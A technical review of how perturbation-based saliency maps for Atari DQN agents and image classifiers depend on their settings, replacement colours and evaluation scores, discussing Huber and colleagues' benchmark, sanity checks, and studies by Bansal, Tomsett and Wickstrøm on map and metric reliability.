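| Occlusion | Patch size 1–10; black or grey; softmax or none | 40 |
| Blur | Radius 1–10 | 10 |
| SARFA | Radius 1–10; black or blur | 20 |
| RISE | 500–3,000 masks; grid size 4–24; p from 0.1 to 0.9; softmax or none | 2,268 |
| LIME with Felzenszwalb segments | Scale 1–101; smoothing 0–1; minimum size 1–8; 1,000–3,000 samples | 1,200 |
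| LIME with SLIC segments | 40–240 segments; compactness 0.001–10; smoothing 0–1; 1,000–3,000 samples | 1,375 |
| LIME with Quickshift segments | Colour ratio 0–0.99; kernel size 1–6; maximum distance 1–4 times the kernel size; 1,000–3,000 samples | 480 |

Felzenszwalb, SLIC and Quickshift are algorithms for dividing an image into superpixels. The printed parameter ranges give 5,393 combinations, not 4,918, so either the search left out some combinations or the ranges aren't exact. The range for Felzenszwalb's minimum size is wrong, because it excludes 0, the value in the best Felzenszwalb settings.

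All but 70 of the combinations belong to RISE and LIME. A search over 2,268 settings is more thorough than one over 10, but with only 10 tuning states, it is also more likely to pick a setting that happens to suit those particular states.

Huber and colleagues chose the highest-scoring setting that took no more than three seconds per map, to finish the final experiments in a reasonable time and keep the methods comparable.

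| Method | Best score (time) | Best setting within three seconds | Its score (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 6.76 (10.94 s) | 2-pixel black patches, no softmax | 2.33 (2.80 s) |
| Blur | 3.08 (5.79 s) | Radius 3 | 0.94 (2.62 s) |
| SARFA | 7.03 (12.05 s) | Radius 2, black | 1.46 (3.00 s) |
| RISE | 3.21 (5.09 s) | 1,000 masks, grid size 8, p = 0.5, no softmax | 2.66 (1.54 s) |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 4.35 (10.73 s) | Scale 21, smoothing 0.5, minimum size 4, 1,000 samples | 2.55 (1.71 s) |
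| LIME, SLIC | 3.99 (3.13 s) | 200 segments, compactness 10, smoothing 0.25, 2,000 samples | 3.86 (2.08 s) |
| LIME, Quickshift | 6.24 (11.38 s) | Kernel size 1, maximum distance 2, colour ratio 0, 1,500 samples | 4.23 (2.75 s) |

The limit hardly affected LIME with SLIC segments, but it ruled out the best occlusion and SARFA settings, both of which hid one pixel at a time. Part of the advantage of single pixels may come from the score, which restores individual pixels in order of salience and so benefits from a fine-grained ranking. Occlusion was among the worst methods in an earlier study of image classifiers, which restored whole patches instead. In the preprint, Huber and colleagues suggest this difference as one possible reason why occlusion did better on Atari games. Another is that a black square in most of these games does mean that no relevant object is present.

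Black patches of 1, 2 and 3 pixels need 7,056, 1,764 and 784 queries per map, and the published running times work out at about 1.6 milliseconds per query for all three sizes. RISE takes about the same time per mask. A blurred query takes about twice as long, so the blur with radius 2 missed the time limit, while black patches of 2 pixels met it with the same number of queries. LIME's running time is harder to predict because it also depends on the number of segments. With Felzenszwalb segments, LIME took up to 33.64 seconds per map.

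Three seconds per map is a sensible limit for a large benchmark, but it is unrelated to fidelity. The sanity checks alone needed about 24,000 maps per method (1,000 states in each of four games, for the original network and five stages of randomisation). At 10.94 seconds per map, one-pixel occlusion would have taken 73 hours, while two-pixel patches would have taken 19. Someone who only wants to explain a few frames can wait 11 seconds for each and use the setting with the higher score.

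The results for the blur are less orderly.

| Radius | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.21 | 3.08 | 0.94 | −0.05 | −0.84 | −2.07 | −3.94 | −0.49 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The score falls steadily from radius 2 to radius 7, then recovers sharply. Testing only radii 3, 5 and 7 would therefore suggest that smaller is always better, and testing only 7 and 9 would suggest the opposite. The dip at 7 could be real, or it could depend on where the circles fell in the 10 frames used. Repeating the search with different states would settle this. Radius 5, which matches the original spacing of Greydanus and colleagues, came eighth out of ten here, though the agents were different.

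Huber and colleagues define the RISE parameter p in two conflicting ways. In their formula, p is the chance of keeping a cell, as it is in the original method and in Huber's (2024) *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. But where they list the ranges, they call p the probability of hiding a pixel. The formula is the better guide, because dividing by p only makes sense if p is the share of masks that leave a pixel visible. The chosen value of 0.5 means the same under both definitions, but the top-scoring value of 0.8 does not, so reusing 0.8 requires first checking how the code defines p.

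The best settings depend a lot on the tuning procedure, as the preprint shows. In that version, Huber and colleagues used five frames, black replacement only, and softmax probabilities instead of Q-values and advantages. The top five SLIC settings all had 80 segments in the preprint and 200 in the published search. The best grid size for RISE was 18 in the preprint and 11 in the published version. One-pixel black patches were best both times, which makes that result more credible than the others.

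### A recipe for a settings search

The steps below follow the published search, with changes to address the weaknesses described above.

1. Decide whether the map should explain the agent's choice of action or its estimate of the state value. Track the advantage for the choice of action and the Q-value for the state value. If both matter, run two searches and keep two settings.
2. Choose a replacement value that means something in the game, such as the background colour if the question is which objects matter. Run the insertion score with a second replacement too, and report the two results separately.
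3. Record two streams of play for every game, from different starting conditions. Use one for tuning and keep the other for the final evaluation.
4. List the settings and their ranges. Time a single query and multiply by the number of queries per map, settings and states to estimate the cost.
5. Score a few dozen cheap settings on the whole tuning stream, including some from each method and some at the ends of the ranges. Look for a small, diverse set of states that ranks them in nearly the same order, then check that set on settings that played no part in choosing it.
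6. For every setting and every chosen state, make the map and calculate the insertion score. Score some random maps as well, as Huber and colleagues did in their final benchmark, to show what an uninformative map would achieve.
7. Divide each Q-value curve by the output for the original frame, after checking that this output is positive and not close to zero. Leave advantages undivided. Then split the states in half and check that both halves favour similar settings.
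8. Set a time limit that fits the intended use, and record the best setting both with and without it. Rerun the leading settings and their nearest neighbours on fresh tuning states, and be suspicious of a winner whose neighbours do badly.
9. Evaluate the chosen setting on the second stream, using unstandardised areas for any comparison between methods. Add a test that the search did not optimise, such as a sanity check or a change to the game itself.

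## What the tuned Atari maps captured and missed

After choosing one setting for each method, Huber and colleagues made maps of 1,000 states from each of the four games and tested them in two ways. The sanity check tests whether a map changes when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. The insertion score measures how quickly the agent's output rises as the highest-ranked pixels are restored.

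Each game had its own DQN, trained with rewards scaled so that the smallest possible reward was 1. Random maps, which rank the pixels in no meaningful order, provided baseline insertion scores. If a method scores no better than these maps, the test provides no evidence that its ranking is meaningful.

### Randomising the layers

The sanity check comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by Adebayo and colleagues. They found that some popular maps of image classifiers, including those from the gradient method guided backpropagation, hardly depended on what the network had learned. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods Adebayo's team tested fully passed. Huber and colleagues believe they were the first to run the check on several perturbation-based methods, for any kind of model.

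They randomised the output layer first, then the layer before it as well, and so on until the whole network was random. At each stage they made a new map and compared it with the original in three ways:

- Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which the two maps rank the pixels.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, here 7 by 7 pixels.
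- The third measure summarises the direction of the edges in each small cell of a map as a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), then correlates the histograms of the two maps.

Random weights can also turn a map into its negative, which marks the same regions with the opposite sign. Huber and colleagues therefore compared the original with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity. To check that unrelated maps score low, they compared 100 pairs of random maps and found average similarities between 0.009 and 0.037.

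Most methods passed, and their maps depended on the network's weights about as much as those of the best gradient methods in earlier studies. The main exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when only the output layer was random. That layer turns the network's internal features into Q-values, so it most directly influences which action the agent chooses.

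Two modified versions showed that the problem lay in the scoring rule rather than the blur. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Keeping the blur but scoring only the Q-value of the analysed action, as occlusion does, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

The formula shows why. Let Δh be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and w_a the output weights for action a. The Q-value of that action then changes by w_a · Δh, and the blur method's score is:

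S = ½ × Σₐ (w_a · Δh)²

If two actions swap their output weights, the agent may move left where it used to move right, but the sum contains the same terms, so every score stays the same. With random weights, the sum is on average proportional to the squared length of Δh. The map then shows where blurring changes the hidden layer, regardless of which action the change favours.

Huber and colleagues blame the result on including all actions, which Puri and colleagues had also criticised. But the modified version's occlusion rule also keeps the sign of the change instead of squaring it. Squaring may account for part of the result, since even a single squared term tends to be large where Δh is large. Scoring only the squared change in the chosen action's Q-value would separate the two effects.

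LIME did well on rank correlation and SSIM, but its maps had very similar HOGs before and after randomisation. Huber and colleagues think the superpixels cause this. LIME divides a given frame into the same superpixels whatever the weights are, so their borders appear as hard edges in the same places in every map, and HOGs are built to capture edges. This explanation is convincing and would be easy to confirm by giving the superpixels random scores and measuring how similar the resulting maps are. The 100 pairs of random maps couldn't reveal the problem because they had no shared borders.

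### What passing the check is worth

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the check as a necessary condition, one that even the simplest method should satisfy. It isn't a sufficient one. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that meaningless noise passes it almost perfectly. SSIM includes this factor, where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two image patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant:

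(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Two unrelated noise patches have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is also close to zero, which counts as a large change. If the random maps of Huber and colleagues were drawn anew each time, they would look extremely sensitive to the agent's weights.

Even a faithful map can fail the check. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still respond to the same parts of the image. A pixel that doesn't affect the lower layers can't affect the output before or after randomisation, so a faithful map should give it a low score both times. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, which does badly on this check, clearly beat several gradient methods when they tested the maps by occluding parts of the image. They warn against using the check to rank methods.

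Their warning applies less to the blur maps. Both versions used the same agents, frames and blurred circles, and neither involves random sampling, so extra noise can't explain why one responded more to the output layer. The original version may still accurately show how much the Q-values change overall, but it is poor evidence of why the agent preferred one action. Researchers still use the check in a limited role. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to an image classifier as a "complementary diagnostic tool".

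### State value and advantage in Pac-Man

These are the average insertion scores for Pac-Man, for each combination of output and replacement value.

| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black) | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA (black) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
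| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 2.83 | 0.46 | 0.64 | −0.43 |
| LIME, Quickshift | 2.49 | 0.67 | 0.94 | −0.44 |
| LIME, SLIC | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

With black replacement, occlusion had the highest score for the Q-value and SARFA the highest for the advantage. The same two methods scored highest in Frostbite, occlusion with 5.65 for the Q-value and SARFA with 1.22 for the advantage. In Space Invaders, SARFA again scored highest for the advantage (0.59), but all three versions of LIME narrowly beat occlusion for the Q-value. A map that accurately shows what the agent's estimate depends on may therefore be a poor guide to what its choice depends on.

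Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by the one for the complete frame, so occlusion's average of 3.08 means that the partly restored frames had about three times the Q-value of the complete one. Besides restoring the agent's original estimate quickly, occlusion gains from its signed scores, which let it leave threats such as ghosts until last. The blur method can't do this, so its score of 0.66 may understate how well it finds the pixels that matter. Testing the single-action version of the blur method on insertion would show how much of the gap between the two scores comes from the sign.

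The Q-value also includes the advantage, so it isn't a pure measure of state value. Occlusion scores are simple differences, so each pixel's Q-value score is its advantage score plus its score for the mean Q-value. A researcher can make all three maps from the same queries. An occlusion map of the advantage would be a natural comparison for SARFA, but the benchmark didn't include one. Such maps also seem to be rare elsewhere. In the survey by Saulières, four perturbation-based works score changes in the policy and state value, four use the Q-value and one uses the advantage.

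### Swapping the colour

Black occlusion did worse than random maps in Pac-Man on both outputs when noise was the replacement. Huber and colleagues suspected the occlusion colour was responsible, so they changed it from black to grey and kept the other settings the same. The table shows the insertion scores for the Q-value.

| Game | Replacement in the test | Black occlusion | Grey occlusion | Random |
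|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man | Noise | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite | Black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite | Noise | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders | Noise | −0.70 | 0.07 | −1.10 |
| Breakout | Black | 3.16 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
| Breakout | Noise | −0.72 | −0.83 | −2.21 |

In Pac-Man and Frostbite, whether occlusion is among the best methods or no better than chance depends only on the colour. Replacing black with blur reversed SARFA's results for the advantage in the same way. In Pac-Man, its score fell from 1.70 to 0.23 in the black test and rose from −0.74 to 1.12 in the noise test. In Frostbite, it fell from 1.22 to 0.30 in the black test and rose from 0.20 to 0.73 in the noise test.

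The background probably explains much of the occlusion result. Covering black background with black changes nothing, so a black-occlusion map marks plain background as irrelevant. This suits the black test, in which the background is never missing. The noise test replaces the background too, and the agent's output may depend on restoring it. A grey patch on an empty corridor looks like a new object, so grey occlusion measures how the agent reacts when the background changes. The noise was also mid-grey on average. It is less obvious why blur suits the noise test. Blur's designers wanted to avoid dependence on a particular colour, and Huber and colleagues were surprised to find it just as sensitive to the replacement used in the test.

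RISE came closest to working in every variant. It beat the random maps in 14 of the 16 combinations of game and variant, compared with 8 to 11 for the other tuned methods. But it usually scored well below occlusion or SARFA maps made with the same replacement as the test.

### Standard deviations, random maps and Breakout

The published scores have large standard deviations. Black occlusion's score of 3.08 in Pac-Man has a standard deviation of 3.2, and its score of 0.54 has one of 1.3. These measure how much the score varies from state to state. The uncertainty in the average is smaller. For 1,000 independent states, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √1,000, or about 0.10 and 0.04.

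States from one stream of play are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. But even if the 1,000 states carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the standard error of the 3.08 would be about 0.45, and the gap between black and grey occlusion in that test, 2.76, would be about six times that. The colour reversal in Pac-Man is therefore very unlikely to be due to the particular states sampled.

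Random maps had a higher average than every tuned method for the advantage with noise replacement in two games, Frostbite (0.40, against 0.38 for the best tuned method) and Space Invaders (0.89, against 0.87). The standard deviations were 1.2 in Frostbite and around 4 in Space Invaders, so differences of 0.02 are meaningless. The best tuned maps did no better than chance in these games, but the results don't show that they did worse. SARFA's 0.20 in Frostbite looks worse than chance, though. Changing the replacement helped in Frostbite, where grey occlusion scored 0.66 and SARFA with blur scored 0.73. In Space Invaders, both scored just over 1, which is too close to 0.89 to be a clear improvement.

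Random maps also restore isolated pixels all over the frame, while most saliency maps restore connected patches. A network may respond differently to these two patterns regardless of what the patches contain. The agent's own map from an unrelated frame would be a fairer baseline, because it would restore similar patches but in locations unrelated to the current frame.

A large standard deviation matters to someone who wants to explain a single frame, because the method with the best average may do badly on that frame. Counting how often one method beats another on the same state would be more useful for this purpose, and it would remove the variation caused by some states scoring high under every method.

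Breakout doesn't fit the pattern. LIME did best there overall, and with Felzenszwalb segments it scored 7.48 for the Q-value under black replacement, while occlusion scored 3.16. LIME with SLIC segments came first or second in all four variants. Changing occlusion from black to grey lowered its Q-value score in the black test, as usual, but didn't raise it in the noise test. LIME may have done better because a superpixel can remove or restore a whole block of bricks at once, whereas a 2-pixel patch removes only a tiny part of the wall. Huber and colleagues don't test this. Breakout also had the largest standard deviations, up to 9.7.

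Each game had only one agent, so the standard deviations don't measure how much the results would change with another agent. This could matter a lot in Breakout. When Beylier and colleagues trained DQNs with larger replay buffers (which store past experience for the agent to learn from again), the bricks' share of saliency rose from about 25% to about 60%. If a single training setting changes what a DQN relies on this much, part of the difference between Breakout and the other games may come from the particular agent rather than the game.

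### The displayed score

The score display at the edge of the Pac-Man screen shows the distinction between state value and advantage most clearly. Huber and colleagues report that the other methods frequently highlighted the display, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did.

If hiding the displayed score lowers the Q-value of every action by 5, occlusion gives the display a saliency of 5, while SARFA gives it zero, as it did with White's queen in the chess example. Both maps are correct, because the display affects the agent's estimate of future reward but not its choice of action.

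Huber and colleagues note that, under the rules of Pac-Man, a player doesn't need to know the score to choose the right move. That describes good play, but DQNs play Pac-Man badly and may use the score anyway. In experiments with Amidar, changing the displayed score changed how well the agent did, which shows that an agent's behaviour can depend on information it doesn't need.

SARFA can also miss a real influence. Suppose there are only two actions, with Q-values of 50 and 40, and hiding the score display lowers the first to 45. The chosen action's advantage halves, from 5 to 2.5, but its softmax probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993, so SARFA gives the display a score of about 0.01. Low SARFA saliency on the score display is therefore good evidence that hiding it wouldn't change the action, but weaker evidence that the display has no effect on the comparison between actions. Changing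 the digits during play and recording the agent's actions would test both conclusions.

### A narrower question for each setting

Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can be used to answer the general question "What was the most relevant input region for the agent's decision?" Each can be used to answer a more specific question, which depends on what replaces the perturbed pixels and which output is measured. They suggest that SARFA with black replacement shows which objects' presence mattered to the agent's choice of action in Pac-Man, and that black occlusion shows the same for its evaluation of the state. They advise researchers to define their question before searching for settings that fit it.

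The results support this conclusion more firmly for the output than for the replacement. Estimating how good a position is and choosing a move are different tasks, so even a perfect method would need a separate map for each. The dependence on colour is harder to defend, because a researcher may want to know what happens when an object disappears, but hardly anyone needs to know the effect of turning part of a corridor grey. Huber and colleagues concede that this dependence "might be seen as a flaw" of current methods.

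When the map and the test replace pixels in the same way, a high score is also only moderate evidence that the map answers its narrower question correctly, because both make the same assumption about what an absent pixel looks like. A ranking that works in both nearly complete and nearly empty frames has captured something about how the agent responds to black pixels. It is less certain that the ranking has captured the presence of objects, because the tuned patches are only 2 pixels wide and usually hide part of an object, such as a ghost, without removing it.

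### Later comparisons

No later study appears to have repeated the benchmark with both outputs and both replacements, but several have extended or challenged parts of it. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that includes DQNs for Breakout and Pong. It compares the blur method and SARFA with three methods that use gradients or backpropagation. Two of its five measures replace either the important or the unimportant features with a reference value such as zero, and check whether the agent's output still matches the original. None of the five measures gives separate results for state value and advantage. Given the colour reversal, a ranking based on zeros may not hold for another reference value.

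In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) more directly challenge maps made by perturbing one region at a time. They argue that such maps miss the joint effect of several regions, so the highlighted pixels may not lead the agent to the same action when shown on their own. Their alternative, VisionMask, is a network that learns to draw a separate map for each action. It is trained to highlight areas that are enough for the agent to choose that action, while leaving the agent as undecided as possible when it sees only the rest.

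Zuo and colleagues report that VisionMask was more faithful than the blur method, SARFA, LIME and RISE across six environments, including Ms. Pac-Man. They measured this partly with insertion and deletion scores, which give VisionMask an advantage similar to that of a matching colour because it is trained to optimise nearly what they measure. VisionMask also requires a choice of replacement. Of the several that Zuo and colleagues tried, each environment's background gave the best results, which agrees with the success of black patches in Pac-Man and Frostbite.

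When Beylier and colleagues repeated their analysis of Breakout and Space Invaders with other saliency methods, they found the differences between algorithms every time, but the share of saliency given to each object varied. For two of the algorithms, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did. Comparisons between agents may therefore be less sensitive to the choice of method than statements about what one agent relies on, although the study didn't vary the replacement value.

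Work on Shapley values takes the distinction between outputs further. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates separate scores for the probability of an action and the expected return. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, the benchmark's Q-value and advantage maps cover predictions and behaviour but not outcomes. For instance, the maps can't show whether a Pac-Man agent that never saw the score would collect fewer points.

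Cheng and colleagues describe a common test that does measure this, in which researchers remove the features an explanation marks as critical and record how much worse the agent performs. Removing features that affect only the agent's estimate of the state value doesn't change its performance, because its actions stay the same. The test still needs a value to replace the removed features, and this remains a problem. *ReShap* (2026), which explains an agent through a simpler copy of its policy, warns that naive masking can produce out-of-distribution states and unreliable attributions.

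## Unstable maps and unstable scores in image classification

Most evidence on how much settings affect saliency maps and the scores used to tune them comes from image classifiers. The numbers won't transfer to Atari or chess, but researchers apply occlusion and LIME to agents with little change and tune them with scores designed for classifiers. Weaknesses caused by random sampling or a fixed patch size should therefore affect agents too, though those caused by the use of photographs, or by probabilities being unable to exceed 1, may not carry over.

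### Changing one setting at a time

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much a map changes when a researcher alters one setting and leaves the others at their defaults. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist small pixel changes designed to mislead it (adversarial training). They tested seven saliency methods, four of which use only gradients. The other three were sliding-patch occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, which uses gradient descent to learn a small mask that lowers the class probability by blurring the pixels under it.

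They compared the maps using rank correlation, SSIM and HOGs, the measures that Huber and colleagues later used in their sanity checks. They also calculated insertion and deletion scores and a localisation error, which measures how badly a map locates the main object in the photograph. The table gives some results for ResNet-50. An SSIM of 1 means identical maps, and the last column shows how much a single photograph's insertion score varied.

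| Setting varied | Values compared | SSIM, ordinary network | SSIM, adversarially trained | Insertion score, ordinary network | Its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: patch size | 29 pixels with 5, 17, 41 and 53 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.149 |
| Occlusion: patch size | 53 pixels with 52 and 54 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.023 |
| LIME: random seed | One seed with four others | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.042 |
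| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | One seed with four others | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.056 |
| SmoothGrad: sample count | 50 samples with 100 to 800 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.039 |

The random seed is the most arbitrary of these settings, because it only determines which superpixels LIME hides. Yet changing it altered the ordinary network's maps more than any other change in the table did. The insertion score changed by only about 6% of its mean, so it is little help in deciding which map to trust.

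Large changes in patch size had the opposite effect. The maps were fairly similar by SSIM, but the insertion score varied by 31% of its mean. SSIM may be misleading here because small patches often produced nearly blank maps, and SSIM treats two nearly blank areas as alike. Even changing the patch width by one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, moved the localisation error of the ordinary networks by about a quarter of its mean.

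Bansal and colleagues showed the effect of patch size by placing a tennis ball on a black background 224 pixels wide and running occlusion with patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave blank maps because they hid too little of the ball to change the classifier's prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch size until it was larger than the ball.

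An Atari frame can contain a tiny ball and a wide wall of bricks, so no single patch size is likely to suit both. The blank maps may be less of a problem for agents. The classifier gave "tennis ball" a probability of at least 0.985, and this close to 1, the softmax output barely changes when the logits do. A Q-value has no such upper limit, so a small patch could still have a measurable effect.

Whether to raise or lower a parameter can also depend on the network. When Bansal and colleagues raised the blur radius of Meaningful Perturbation from 5 to 30, its maps became noisier and more scattered for the ordinary ResNet-50, but smoother and more concentrated for the adversarially trained version. A blur width tuned on one agent may therefore need rechecking on another, even if both play the same game.

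### Why averages hid the changes

Papers usually report the average score over a dataset, and this average can stay the same while individual maps change. Suppose one random seed gives two photographs insertion scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and another seed gives them 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.7 for both seeds, although each photograph's score changes by 0.2.

Bansal and colleagues calculated the variation for single photographs and for the dataset average. For LIME on ResNet-50, a single photograph's insertion score varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.042. If these changes are independent from one photograph to the next, the standard deviation of the average over 1,735 photographs is only 0.042/√1,735, or about 0.001.

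Averaging doesn't cancel out the effect of a setting that pushes most photographs' scores in the same direction. Varying LIME's number of superpixels changed the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as varying the seed did. For Meaningful Perturbation, the number of iterations mattered 74 times as much as the seed, and the blur radius 16.6 times as much. These ratios may understate the seed's importance, since averaging could have shrunk its effect by a factor of about 42 (√1,735). The seed can still determine which region a single map highlights.

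A search that ranks settings by their average score over many frames can select one whose map of any particular frame still depends on the random seed. This should apply to agents as well as image classifiers, because it follows from averaging and not from the kind of image. For LIME with SLIC segments, Huber and colleagues chose 2,000 samples for 200 segments, or 10 per segment. With 50 segments, Bansal and colleagues found that LIME's maps still changed between 500 and 1,000 samples, or 10 and 20 per segment. Running Huber and colleagues' Atari setting with five different seeds would take about 10 seconds per frame and show how much of the map is sampling noise.

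### Why adversarial training gave steadier maps

In an ordinary classifier, the gradient can differ sharply between two almost identical images. So SmoothGrad's average depends on how many noisy copies it uses, and the gradient descent in Meaningful Perturbation can produce different maps from different starting points. Adversarial training makes the output respond more smoothly to small pixel changes. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to a photograph, the rank correlation between the gradient maps before and after was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained classifiers as for ordinary ones. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the average for the ordinary classifiers must have been below 0.03. On an adversarially trained network, Meaningful Perturbation settled after about 10 iterations, instead of the default 300.

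Occlusion and LIME gained less from adversarial training. LIME's maps were steadier by SSIM but not consistently by the other two measures. The larger changes in occlusion's patch size affected the adversarially trained ResNet-50 more than the ordinary one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the training protects against changes to individual pixels but not to whole patches or superpixels, and a rough calculation supports this. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, covering a colour patch of 29 by 29 pixels with a value that differs by 0.3 throughout changes the image by √(29 × 29 × 3) × 0.3, or about 15 in Euclidean distance, while the training covered changes of only up to 3.

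Adversarial training is therefore unlikely to make an agent's occlusion maps more stable. It also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 56%, and it produces a different network, whose maps can't explain the original network's decisions.

A steady map is not necessarily faithful either, since a map that is always blank never changes. Averaging over more noisy copies of the image in SmoothGrad made the maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 up to 1.4 times as similar to the gradient maps of the adversarially trained one. Smoothing can therefore hide a real difference between two networks, which matters when researchers use such maps to compare agents.

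### Segments and sampling in later studies

Later work shows that the choice of segments can matter as much as the sampling. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, trained networks to recognise disease and damage in barley grains. Segmenting the same grain in two ways gave visibly different LIME maps of the same network. This single published example doesn't show how common the problem is, but the cause is general, because LIME can't mark anything smaller than a segment.

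Tětková and colleagues also warn that published settings don't work on images unlike those in the original papers. Atari frames differ from photographs even more than images of grains do, which supports retuning LIME's segments for games. However, Tětková and colleagues argue that explanations can't be tuned automatically, because no single measure captures their overall quality. Huber and colleagues did tune automatically, but they first had to choose a score, and their settings are the best only by that score.

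Two estimates of the same quantity can also disagree. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of scoring how much each column of a relational database matters to a neural network. Two of them, Monte Carlo sampling and Kernel SHAP, estimate the same Shapley values. Their rankings often agreed on the top columns but differed in several tasks, even after each estimate had apparently settled. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two methods make their estimates. When the two estimates disagree, at least one must still be inaccurate. A saliency map may therefore be inaccurate even if it no longer changes as samples are added.

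### How reliable the scores are

If the maps are unstable, a researcher needs a dependable score to choose between them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) tested such scores using three kinds of reliability from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. The scores they tested are calculated by degrading an image in the order a map gives and tracking the model's output, as in deletion.

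| Test | Question | What a poor result means |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater reliability | Do different images rank the saliency methods in the same order? | The method with the best average may be a bad choice for the next image |
| Inter-method reliability | Do images that score well with one saliency method also score well with another? | The score depends on the pairing of image and method |
| Internal consistency | Do different fidelity scores agree with one another? | The scores measure different things under one name |

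Tomsett and colleagues found that the scores were unreliable at measuring fidelity for the classifier they studied. They couldn't identify the cause, because the network, the saliency method and the score jointly affect the result. Some of the disagreement could be legitimate, since a classifier may rely on a compact region in one photograph and on scattered details in another, and different saliency methods may suit the two. Even a good score would then rank the methods differently on different images.

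The first test would be easy to repeat on agents. The Atari benchmark has insertion scores for 1,000 states per game, so the test could treat each state as a rater of the tuned methods.

### Choosing a score's settings to favour a method

A score that removes or restores pixels needs its own replacement value and step size. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, asked how far someone could change the result of a comparison by varying such settings within the range that other researchers would accept. Let F(e, a) be the score of map e when the score uses setting a, with higher values better, and let A be the set of acceptable settings. They define two kinds of manipulation:

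- Intra-manipulation improves the score of one method. It chooses the a in A that maximises F(e, a).
- Inter-manipulation improves one method, m, relative to its competitors. It chooses the a in A that maximises F(e_m, a) − Σ F(e_m′, a), where the sum covers all the other methods m′.

Their experiments used a deletion-style score, for which a smaller area is better, so the search runs in the opposite direction. They varied the number of pixels removed per step (three values), the replacement (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur) and whether to normalise the maps, which gives 18 combinations. If normalising leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, it can't affect the area, and only nine combinations differ.

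Changing only the replacement reversed a result. These are the scores of three methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first even though the maps and the network are the same, and either replacement would look normal in a published paper.

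The largest changes in Wickstrøm and colleagues' results may overstate the improvement, because the area seems to grow with the number of steps. Intra-manipulation cut LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86. But removing 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 reduces the number of steps from 28 to 14, which would roughly halve the area even if the maps did no better. If the lower score comes from 14 steps, the average output per step fell from 0.90 to 0.56, which is still a large improvement but much smaller than the drop in the raw scores.

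Rankings avoid this problem because all three methods use the same number of steps in each comparison. The next table shows which method ranks best with the usual settings and after inter-manipulation in favour of each method.

| Dataset | Usual settings | Favouring LRP | Favouring gradient | Favouring Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Gradient | LRP | Gradient | Gradient |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient |
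| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | LRP | LRP | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient |

On the X-rays, a researcher could make any of the three methods win, though sometimes by tiny margins (19.55 against 19.95 for Kernel SHAP). On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, the winner never changed. But these searches maximise a difference between scores and don't require the favoured method to come first. Across all the ImageNet settings, gradient maps had the worst average rank, so they must have lost under many settings that the searches didn't select. The table therefore probably understates how easily the order can change.

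A researcher can carry out the same search informally, and without bad intentions, by trying several replacements and keeping the one that gives a sensible-looking ranking. Researchers who work with agents have the same freedom, which Huber and colleagues limited by reporting all four of their insertion variants.

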